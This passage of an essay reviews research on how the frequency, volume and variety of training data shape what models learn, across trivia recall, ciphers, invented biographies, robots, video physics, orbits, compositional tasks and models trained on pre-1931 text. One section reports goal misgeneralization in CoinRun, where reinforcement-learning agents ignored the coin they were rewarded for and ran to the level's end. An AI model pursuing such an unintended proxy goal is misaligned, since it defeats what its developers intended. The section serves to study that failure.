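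The count still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. Hutter's memoriser needs to see a fact only once, so it would have got nearly all of these right. Real models of this kind evidently needed much more repetition. The singleton bound doesn't cover this problem, because it concerns facts the model has never seen.

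At that rate of about ten points per tenfold increase, five times as much text would add around seven points. Kandpal and colleagues also doubted that more varied sources would help much. They compared five text collections that different teams had assembled in different ways and found that the same facts tended to be common or rare in all of them. The rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between their image sets. A new crawl of the web may therefore seem to add variety but have mostly the same gaps.

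Correlations alone don't show that the documents caused the knowledge, so Kandpal and colleagues ran an experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then chose 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a new model on what was left. The new model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while the two models were about equally bad on questions that had few.

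The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the new model also had less training, but Kandpal and colleagues say this made it only slightly worse overall. The experiment is good evidence that models need the relevant documents, but weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because it compared only all of the documents with none of them.

They also estimated how large a model would have to be to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Extending the trend for BLOOM gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of BLOOM-176B, although their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. No trend is reliable when extended that far, so the estimate mainly shows that increasing size alone was impractical for models of that generation. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on questions about rare subjects, still cites this work as evidence that larger models struggle with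 rare facts, though the citation adds no new measurement.

### Unlikely answers to easy puzzles

It is not very surprising that a model knows little about an obscure person. The frequency constraint would be more serious if it also affected tasks that require no obscure knowledge. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "dog" becomes "eph". The same rule decodes every message, whether or not it makes sense.

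In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, because they had learned by predicting text. As they predicted, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable series of words (*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, 2025).

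A preference for likely text helps when a message is smudged or ambiguous, because a reader can guess the missing letters. But an intact cipher determines every letter, so the preference helps only if the model decodes them unreliably.

The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Whether that is a smaller gap than GPT-4's depends on how one measures it:

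| | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on likely answers | 51% | 92% |
| Accuracy on unlikely answers | 13% | 47% |
| Difference | 38 points | 45 points |
| Likely accuracy divided by unlikely accuracy | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlikely errors divided by likely errors | 1.8 | 6.6 |

The two tests may have grouped the messages differently, so small differences between the columns mean little. But o1 clearly improved a lot on both kinds of message, though its accuracy still depended on how probable the message was. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely, on ciphers and on three other tasks, including Pig Latin and reversing a list of words.

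These figures stop at o1, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed in the models of 2025 and 2026. Repeating the same test on newer models might not settle this, because a model that can write and run a short program should decode nearly every message, whether or not the text is likely. The difference in accuracy would then disappear even if the model itself still favoured likely text. A better test would forbid such tools and use messages long enough to cause some errors, or would compare how many tokens the model needs for likely and unlikely messages.

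### Are rare things simply harder?

Rare things might be difficult for reasons other than their rarity. For example, rarely photographed birds may look very much alike, and obscure facts may involve unusual names. Models would then be less accurate on things that appear less often in their training data, even if the number of appearances itself had no effect.

Kandpal and colleagues checked this by looking at how well people answered the same questions when given the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, probably because those questions tend to be simple and the articles short. But reading an answer is different from remembering it, so the result doesn't completely rule out the objection. A more decisive test uses invented facts of equal difficulty and controls how often the model sees each one.

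Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. They picked each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, so no person was systematically harder to learn than another. They then measured, in bits, how much of this information the models had stored. One person's details come to about 48 bits.

Models stored about two bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit when trained on each fact 100 times. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the details of nearly four million people after 1,000 exposures, or nearly two million after 100. Frequency matters when difficulty is equal, but in this experiment cutting exposures tenfold only halved the knowledge stored.

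That experiment used only biographies. When seven of every eight training tokens were "junk" text instead, models with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. Increasing the exposures to 1,000 made up for most of this loss, bringing the models within a factor of 1.3 of what they had stored from 100 exposures without junk.

Allen-Zhu and Li reduced this loss of knowledge without adding exposures by putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia. Nobody told the models what the marker meant, but the loss at 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. Rarity does reduce how much a model learns, but the same number of examples can leave it with very different amounts of knowledge.

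### A threshold for rare facts

Models trained on a mixture of data can also fail to learn rare facts altogether. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and varied the share of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the training text or less. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only once they exceeded 30%.

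With the share fixed at 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the same model for 16 times as long. Its accuracy was still close to zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set of biographies, also learned almost nothing after each had appeared about 200 times.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and that training uses it wherever it reduces the average loss most. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A/M^α. One more unit of capacity then reduces that loss by about Aα/M^(α+1), so the benefit gets smaller as the model grows. Using the same unit to store a fact reduces the loss in proportion to f, the fact's share of the training text. Storing the fact is worthwhile only if f is above a threshold, which is proportional to

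1/M^(α+1).

Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, so the threshold should fall with an exponent of about 1.28. They measured 1.15, which means a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. They also found a roughly similar pattern in three families of published models, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often facts occur on the web.

More examples from the same source raise every fact's count but leave its share of the text unchanged. A model too small to store every fact would not learn the rarest ones, even with unlimited data from that source. Hutter's memoriser doesn't have this problem because its memory is unlimited.

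Discarding data can even help. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up as much as 30% of its training data. When Gu and colleagues removed about 44% of the biographies, so that the rest appeared more often, the model reached about 40% accuracy on the whole collection. They also condensed real Wikipedia biographies into a name, a birth date and an occupation, and added these short versions to the originals. The model then learned up to 20 times as many facts, although the total share of biographical text was the same.

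The models in these experiments were small, and real text is far less uniform than invented biographies. Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to differ between kinds of knowledge, so a real collection may not show a sudden jump. But the results answer the objection about difficulty, because the same biographies went from almost unknown to mostly known when only their share of the text changed.

### Facts and procedures

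A model could not learn arithmetic if it had to see every sum many times. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which training documents influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical ones. Both models were made by Cohere, and they had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

Ideally, researchers would delete each document in turn, retrain the model and see how its answer changed, but this is impossible for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues instead used influence functions, which estimate from the trained model how much a small change in a document's weight during training would have changed the probability of the answer. They ranked 5 million documents by this estimate for each of 80 questions per model. As a check, they removed highly ranked documents from a smaller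 training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

The researchers found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Answers missing from the sample don't fully explain these low figures, because for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents elsewhere in the sample that answered individual steps but had little influence.

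The influential documents for mathematics questions mostly showed how to do something. Documents with the formula for the slope of a line between two points, or code to calculate it, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap.

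For a procedure, the relevant count is therefore how often the training data demonstrate it, even though a particular problem may never have appeared there. But a procedure can be too rare for a model to learn. Gu and colleagues replaced the documents about slopes in a mathematical collection with clean worked examples that used random numbers. Small models learned to calculate slopes only when those examples made up a large enough share of the text. Ruis and colleagues don't claim that reasoning is independent of how often something appears in the training data.

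The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant. The study was also limited to tasks that the models already got right at least 80% of the time, and it did not cover the later stage of training in which models learn to follow instructions. It shows how models can succeed at simple mathematics but doesn't explain why they fail at harder problems. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) adds some experimental support, because models trained first on abstract procedures later learned better from ordinary text, code and mathematics.

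### What retrieval changes

A model that can search needs only one document that states a fact. To see how much this helps, Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer to each question. The models' accuracy rose sharply, and they did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, as people had.

In practice, a search system has to find the passage. Kandpal and colleagues tried BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and gave the models its top three results. The models did better at every document count, especially on rare facts. BM25 worked slightly less well for rare facts, so retrieval reduced the models' dependence on frequency but did not quite remove it.

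Retrieval is less obviously useful when a model lacks a skill. A model decoding a cipher already has the message and probably knows the rule, so another description of the rule may not help it apply the rule accurately, but running a program would. For rare concepts in images, Udandarao and colleagues suggest giving the model a written description along with the name, though they leave this for future work. With that description, a model that can recognise a long neck and a pointed bill might identify a grebe even if it has seen very few.

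### Count and share

An audit is a good way to predict which questions a finished model is likely to get wrong, and it strongly supports the frequency constraint for facts that models recall from memory. It is less useful for predicting what more data would do. The LAION-400M network in the table above gains about six points for each tenfold increase in examples. At that rate, its accuracy on the most common group would exceed 100% within five more tenfold increases, so the gains must eventually shrink, but the audit doesn't show at what point.

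A more basic problem is that within one training set, a fact that occurs ten times as often as another also makes up ten times as large a share of the text. An audit of a single model therefore can't show whether accuracy depends on the count or the share. If it depends on the count, adding data from the same source will eventually provide enough examples of everything in that source. If it depends on the share, as it did for Gu and colleagues' small models, the model won't learn rare facts until someone enlarges it or changes the data mixture.

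Comparing training sets can help separate the effect of a concept's count from that of its share, because a concept can have the same count in two sets but a different share in each. The LAION-400M network did better than the CC-3M network on concepts with equally low counts and much smaller shares, so a small share apparently doesn't always prevent a network from learning a concept. But the two sets also differ in their sources and filtering. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment doesn't separate the two effects either, since deleting every document about a fact reduces both its count and its share to zero.

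## Training experiments with controlled data: volume against variety

Researchers who build the training set themselves can add one kind of example and hold everything else fixed, which they can't do when they audit a finished model. This lets them separately measure the effects of more data from the same source and of more varied data, whereas a bigger web crawl usually adds both at once.

### The coin at the end of the level

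CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the right end. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of training data is arbitrarily large, as *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on video game levels where a coin was always at the end, and rewarded them only for reaching it. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

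The coin was at the end of every training level, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. The intended goal could not be identified from the rewards, and the agents' inductive bias determined which goal they learned. A billion more levels of the same kind would not have helped, because the two goals would still have earned the same reward.

"Go to the end" could mean moving right or reaching the wall behind the coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of one network had generalised differently from the same experience.

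An agent's score can make this failure look like partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels reached randomly placed coins in 59% of test levels. A baseline agent, which the researchers used to measure how often an agent reaches the coin in passing, did so in 55.5%. The researchers think the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

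Adding a little variety to the training data helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often, and more randomisation helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about 55% of the time, it loses less than 1% of the total reward by ignoring the coin in those levels, so a small difference in reward was enough to change what the agents learned.

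The new examples don't have to cover every case either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level and then coped with coins anywhere. But a related experiment by Langosco and colleagues was less encouraging. They trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and then let the cheese's position vary within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

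So more varied data can remove an ambiguity that no amount of data from the same source would resolve, but how much varied data is needed differs by task. The researchers also knew which two goals to separate because they had made them coincide. A developer with a trillion words of text has no list of such coincidences and may discover one only when a model fails.

### How many tasks a model needs

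Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many different tasks a model must be trained on before it can solve new ones. The tasks were purely numerical, but each can be pictured as a town with its own formula for house prices. Every house has eight features, and its price is the sum of those features, each multiplied by a weight set for that town, plus random noise. A prompt lists up to 16 houses from one town with their prices, and the model has to predict each house's price from its features and the houses and prices listed before it.

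The model could do this by remembering the towns from training, checking how well each fits the prices in the prompt, and averaging their weights, with better-fitting towns counting for more. No method does better than this on the training towns, but it works badly in a town unlike any of them. The model could instead estimate the weights from the houses in the prompt by ridge regression, a standard statistical method, which is the best choice when the town could be any town.

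Raventós and colleagues trained transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) on 128 million prompts and varied only the number of towns. With up to about 64 towns, the model behaved as if it had memorised them and did badly on new ones. With more towns, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

They then doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts without adding any towns. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 towns, the extra prompts made the model less like ridge regression and worse at new towns. Above the threshold, the extra prompts made the model better at new towns. Adding more data from the same sources can therefore help or hurt, depending on how varied the data already are.

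Above the threshold, the model also did more than fill in gaps between remembered towns. Raventós and colleagues compared it with a version of the remembering method that treats each town as a fuzzy region, and the model still did better, although its error on the training towns was higher than remembering would have given. They suspect that something in the training process favours the more general method, but they don't identify it.

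The required variety also grew slowly with the number of features. The threshold was roughly 16,000 towns with 8 features, 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, so it doubled when the number of features did. The range of possible towns grows exponentially with the number of features, so a method that needed to see something close to each new town would have required far more towns. This is good evidence against the view that models can only reproduce what they have been shown.

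However, the new towns came from the same bell curve as the training towns, and every price was a weighted sum. So the experiment didn't test whether a model trained on such towns could handle one where a garden doubles a house's price. Raventós and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks, so nobody can count them and check whether a language model is above its threshold.

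### Removing a whole style of picture

CLIP, the image-labelling model from the section on frequency, is far better at recognising drawings and paintings than earlier models that learned mostly from photographs. It might have learned a general idea of a dog that carries over to sketches, or it might have seen a lot of sketches of dogs. Earlier researchers removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that it still did well, but about 11 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures remained in the data.

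Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) removed a whole style of image from the training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They used these labels to train classifiers, sorted 200 million images with them, and kept only the images classified with very high confidence. They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of about 57 million images and tested it on cleaned collections of photographs and renditions.

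| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs and 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| 57 million random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing fewer than a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise across styles therefore came from having seen those styles in training.

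Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared models trained on 4 million to 57 million photographs with models trained on random web samples of the same sizes. On most rendition tests, the photograph-only models were about 40% as accurate as the others at every size. The researchers take this stability as a sign that the gap would persist with larger sets. That seems likely, but more photographs could still help. If the models trained on random samples improve as their data grow, a constant ratio means that the photograph-only models improve in the same proportion, though they don't catch up.

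A model trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. It had evidently learned something about dogs that applied to both styles, even if it couldn't fully use it without examples of renditions. The 17.8% accuracy is well above chance on tests with so many categories, although some of this may be due to imperfect filtering. The researchers aimed for 98% precision, which would still leave about a million images in the set that were not plain photographs.

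### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

With robots, researchers can count environments and demonstrations separately, because someone has to visit each room and record each demonstration. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. They used them to train robots to pour water from a bottle into a mug and to put a computer mouse on its mat. Human testers then scored each robot in rooms or with objects that were not in its training data.

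The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number of training rooms and objects, but not of the number of demonstrations. In 16 rooms with four objects each, performance stopped improving at about 800 demonstrations, although more than 6,400 were available. With one object per room, it levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for eight rooms, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. More rooms also helped when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

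This is saturation in Larson's sense, but only for one kind of data. Recording in a seventeenth room would have helped more than thousands of further recordings in the same 16, but someone who stayed in those 16 would have concluded that learning from demonstrations had reached its limit.

Lin and colleagues then had four people spend an afternoon recording two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in 32 rooms. They used one object and 50 demonstrations per room. In eight new rooms with unfamiliar objects, the robots succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials. Success rates for the two earlier tasks were 85% and 92.5%.

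Thirty-two rooms were enough only because these robots' visual system had already learned from a large collection of far more varied images. When Lin and colleagues skipped that step and trained the same system to pour water, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

Removing the last few failures may also take far more data. According to the fitted curve, a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would require 1,191 pairs of room and object, about 37 times as many as the robots had when they scored 0.93. That prediction comes from six points and assumes that the error can fall to zero, so it could be far off. All four tasks were also simple, and each robot learned only one, so the experiments didn't test whether practice at folding towels helps with folding shirts.

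*EgoVerse* (2026) reports a similar comparison using first-person recordings of people doing household tasks, with 16 people, 16 scenes and a fixed number of recorded hours. Models trained on more varied recordings generalised better, and variety of scenes improved results most reliably. But the study measured how closely a model's predicted movements matched recorded ones, and Lin and colleagues found that this kind of error often did not track how well a real robot performed, so the agreement between the studies is encouraging but weaker than it looks.

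### Balls that move too fast

A new kitchen still resembles other kitchens. A harder test uses inputs entirely outside the range of the training data, where a learner needs the rule that produced the examples.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* with computer-generated videos of balls. Each video showed a ball rolling at a constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. They trained video models of several sizes on 30,000 to 3 million clips. They then gave the models the first three frames of a new clip, which are enough to work out how fast a ball is moving, and had them generate the rest.

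For speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest model trained on the most data was nearly perfect. Its average velocity error for a ball at constant speed was 0.012, while the measuring method alone produced an error of 0.010 on the true videos. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. Neither more clips nor a larger model reduced it, even though the ball's motion follows one of the simplest laws of physics.

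Kang and colleagues think the models copy the most similar training example instead. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions may show a slow ball suddenly reversing. If all the balls in training were red and all the squares were blue, a red square may turn into a ball. The models tended to match examples by colour first, then by size, speed and finally shape. Similarly, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

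The training clips did not strictly require anything else, because a rule that applies only up to the fastest speed in training fits them as well as Newton's does, just as "grue" fits the emeralds. People extrapolate here easily, but they have seen many things move at many speeds. The experiment shows that this kind of model didn't find the law from such clips and that a hundred times the data made no difference. It leaves open whether another kind of learner could.

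Commercial video models look much more convincing. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says that Google's Veo-3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way consistent with gravity and conservation of momentum. But bouncing balls are common on video, so a good clip of one tests the model within the range of its training data. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video models capture regularities that go with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether passively watching video can ever be enough, or whether a learner must also be able to act.

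### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict extremely well without having learned the underlying rule. Kepler worked out the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, had also learned Newton's law.

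Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had already been using something like Newton's law.

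The model did badly. The researchers also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. The correct formula multiplies the two masses and divides by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not include distance.

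This test is not entirely fair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, because a heavier planet is pulled harder but is also harder to move. A model given only positions may therefore be unable to work out the mass, and therefore the force, in an unfamiliar system. The learner that Vafa and colleagues used for comparison, which did recover Newton's law, was given the masses. Still, the missing masses can't explain why the model's predicted force had no sensible relationship to distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

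Their work on Othello avoids the problem, because a list of moves determines the position. Models trained on 20 million games chose legal moves at least about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained a model further to reproduce the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the resulting board still had the right legal next moves. The model had kept about as much information about the board as it needed for its original task. Training on a million more games would require the same information, so there is little reason to expect the extra games to teach the model the rest of the board.

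A different learner can recover the law of gravity from orbital data. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who did so with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. The data therefore contained enough information for a learner with suitable assumptions, though a critic can fairly reply that those assumptions came from Newton. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed, and its full title also credits inductive biases. Larson's empirical constraint thus holds for Vafa and colleagues' transformer, but it comes from that transformer and its training task, not from the orbits.

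### New combinations of familiar parts

Kang and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, new combinations of familiar objects. They made videos that each showed four objects from a set of eight, which allows 70 combinations, and kept ten of these combinations for testing. As the training set grew from 600,000 to 6 million videos, the share of physically implausible results on the unseen combinations fell from 67% to 10%. In the same study, more data did not help with unfamiliar speeds. However, the larger training sets also contained more of the combinations, so the improvement on new combinations may be due to variety as much as to volume.

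Researchers call this compositional generalisation. If a model can do it, the frequency constraint applies to the parts but not to their combinations, as with the layered grammar in the section on rare cases.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) give the most optimistic account in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They found that simply increasing data and model size led standard neural networks to generalise to new combinations. According to the abstract, this holds as long as the training data sufficiently cover the space of tasks.

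Other experiments indicate that this condition matters more than the amount of data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data and the coverage of combinations separately, and concluded that generalization came from more diverse data, not from more data alone. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) describes a similar test with image generators. The researchers trained the models on some of the possible pairings of colour and shape and had them draw the others. When the total number of images was fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000, including more pairings helped more than including more images of each pairing.

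"Sufficient" coverage can be a small fraction of all possible combinations. Suppose there are 100 colours and 100 shapes, which make 10,000 pairings. A network that memorised pairings would need to see all 10,000. If a network instead represents a picture as the sum of one contribution from its colour and another from its shape, it has only about 200 contributions to learn, and about 200 well-chosen pairings could determine them all. Uselis and colleagues prove a result of this kind, that a suitable structure allows perfect generalisation from few combinations.

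But if a researcher decides that coverage was sufficient only after seeing a model succeed, the claim that sufficient coverage leads to success can't be proven wrong. Redhardt and colleagues offer something more testable. When their networks succeeded, a simple linear formula could recover the parts of the task from the network's internal activity. They report that this measure was also correlated with failures of image generators to combine familiar concepts. It could in principle predict a failure before anyone sees it, but a correlation doesn't establish that it can.

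Test tasks may also be less new than they appear. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes models that learned to apply several operations in a row to a string of symbols. On a uniform set of tasks, they mastered the training sequences but got none of the unseen ones completely right. On a more diverse set, they had some success. However, accuracy rose with the share of equivalent sequences in the training and test data. Reversing a word twice, for example, has the same effect as leaving it alone, so a model that has learned one can already produce the right output for the other. Some of the models' apparent ability to combine operations may therefore come from having seen equivalent sequences in training.

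Not every result favours variety this clearly. *-CFQ* (2020), a study of questions put to a database, found that new combinations remained difficult at every size of training set, but that larger sets kept helping. Experiments meant to vary diversity sometimes vary the amount of data too. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), success on untrained commands fell from 85.1% to 29% when the researchers cut the vocabulary from six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns to four, four and three. But the robot was always trained on a third of the possible commands, so the number of training commands also fell, from 60 to 16.

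### From small models to large ones

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and some solve problems for which neural networks wouldn't be used in practice. The advantage of variety over volume also appears in larger systems. *CompoWorld* (2026) describes how a language model with 35 billion parameters was trained further on 1,000 records of an agent carrying out tasks with software. Training on tasks that each involved a single program slightly lowered the model's scores on two tests. The model did better on all four tests that the researchers completed when the training tasks combined several programs, scoring 33.3 instead of 12.8 on AutomationBench. The combined tasks were also more complex, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

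*DIVE* (2026) separates volume from variety more cleanly. It trained language models to use software tools, either widening the range of tools from one field to four while keeping the total at 12,000 examples, or adding more examples from the same field. Widening the range gave larger gains on unfamiliar tools. Adding examples from the same field mainly helped with familiar tools, and larger additions often widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar ones. This resembles what Raventós and colleagues saw below their threshold, but in a far more realistic setting.

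The specific numbers may not hold for models of other sizes. A smaller version of Raventós and colleagues' model had a threshold of between 2,048 and 4,096 towns, about an eighth of the larger one's. The larger model could remember towns more easily, so it needed more variety before it switched to the general method. The effect seemed to level off, since widening the larger model didn't raise its threshold. Capacity had the opposite effect with the invented biographies in the previous section, where larger models learned rarer facts. There is therefore no reason to expect 2% of randomised examples, or 32 rooms, to be the right amount for a model a thousand times the size.

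A large model is also trained on much of what these experiments leave out. Web text contains Newton's law and many worked examples of it, so a language model can output the law and a program that applies it to a ball of any speed. We can infer little about that ability from the failures of Kang and colleagues' video models, which are more relevant to systems that have to learn how things move from video alone. Even for those systems, results from small models may be too pessimistic, because training on thousands of kinds of motion favors a general rule more than training on three does.

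But scale has not eliminated the problem either. When Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and DINO, two large image models, on new combinations, the models did better than chance but far from perfectly, which suggests they have only part of the structure that makes combination easy. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024) found that larger language models combined skills better only on tasks whose parts were easy to separate. Those models are now old, and the finding needs repeating on current ones.

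The best test would be to train a large model from scratch with something important missing from its data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues believed that theirs was the largest clean experiment of this kind in 2024, and it used 57 million images, about a seventh of LAION-400M, the collection they started from. Such experiments are expensive, and the chosen material can be hard to remove. Sketches are fairly easy to recognise, but removing gravity from a language model's training data would require finding every passage that mentions, uses or hints at it. It is easier to withhold everything written after a certain date.

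## Models trained only on text from before a historical date

Text written before 1905 contains no later discoveries, so researchers can ask a language model trained only on that text about relativity without worrying that it will repeat the answer from its training data. Nobody can search a modern training set well enough to rule that out.

Researchers have to train a new model on old text because telling a current model to pretend that it is 1904 doesn't work nearly as well. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. Owain Evans calls the models trained on old text "vintage" language models.

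### The Einstein Test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at an AI conference in New Delhi. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), a machine would be given all human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it discovers general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis expects a system to pass within a decade. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had earlier suggested testing models on a recent discovery that they should not know about yet.

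In a more detailed version of the Einstein Test, developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. The testers describe the problems scientists faced at the time, and the system works on them until it produces a solution or stops without one. It passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

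The system may also request experiments, and the testers supply the results of any that scientists of the period could have done. This makes the test fairer, since Einstein could also read about new experiments, but it gives the system interventional data, so a pass would not show that reading old text is enough.

The testers' description of the problem can also give away part of the solution. One suggestion for special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, is to ask the system to explain why moving clocks run slow. No experiment had detected this effect, called time dilation, by 1905. Einstein derived it from his theory, so asking about it gives the system a large hint.

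### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest vintage model they knew of at the time. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose that cutoff because works published through 1930 are out of copyright in the United States.

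They planned to release a larger model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter version as one of the largest historical models, so the larger model had probably not been released by then.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. The twin scored higher on standard tests on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models scored similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

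Levine and colleagues' most interesting experiment tested whether a model trained on no text about digital computers could write programs in Python, a language from 1991. Each prompt gave a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, then a new problem. The model had 100 attempts at each problem, and one correct program was enough to solve it. They ran this test on pairs of vintage and modern models of increasing scale. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, which had been trained on code from the web, but their scores rose slowly and steadily with the amount of training computation. The experiment doesn't show how much of that rise came from additional data.

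Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message with a shift cipher, and the model had to write a function that decodes the message. The model copied the line and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

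That may be too generous. A model that makes the right change in 3% of its attempts has a 95% chance of making it at least once in 100. But there are thousands of ways to change one character in that line, so 100 random changes would very probably all be wrong. Although the model had not learned to program, it had learned something from pre-1931 text that made the minus sign a likely choice.

Levine and colleagues also tested talkie on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They calculated how improbable each description was under the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable than those of earlier events, particularly for the 1950s and 1960s, after which the improbability levelled off. This is a first attempt at measuring whether a model can predict the future, but it does not separate unexpected events from unfamiliar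 wording. A sentence about a satellite launch may be improbable because satellites were hard to predict from the training text or because the words people later used for them rarely appear in it.

### Leaks from the future

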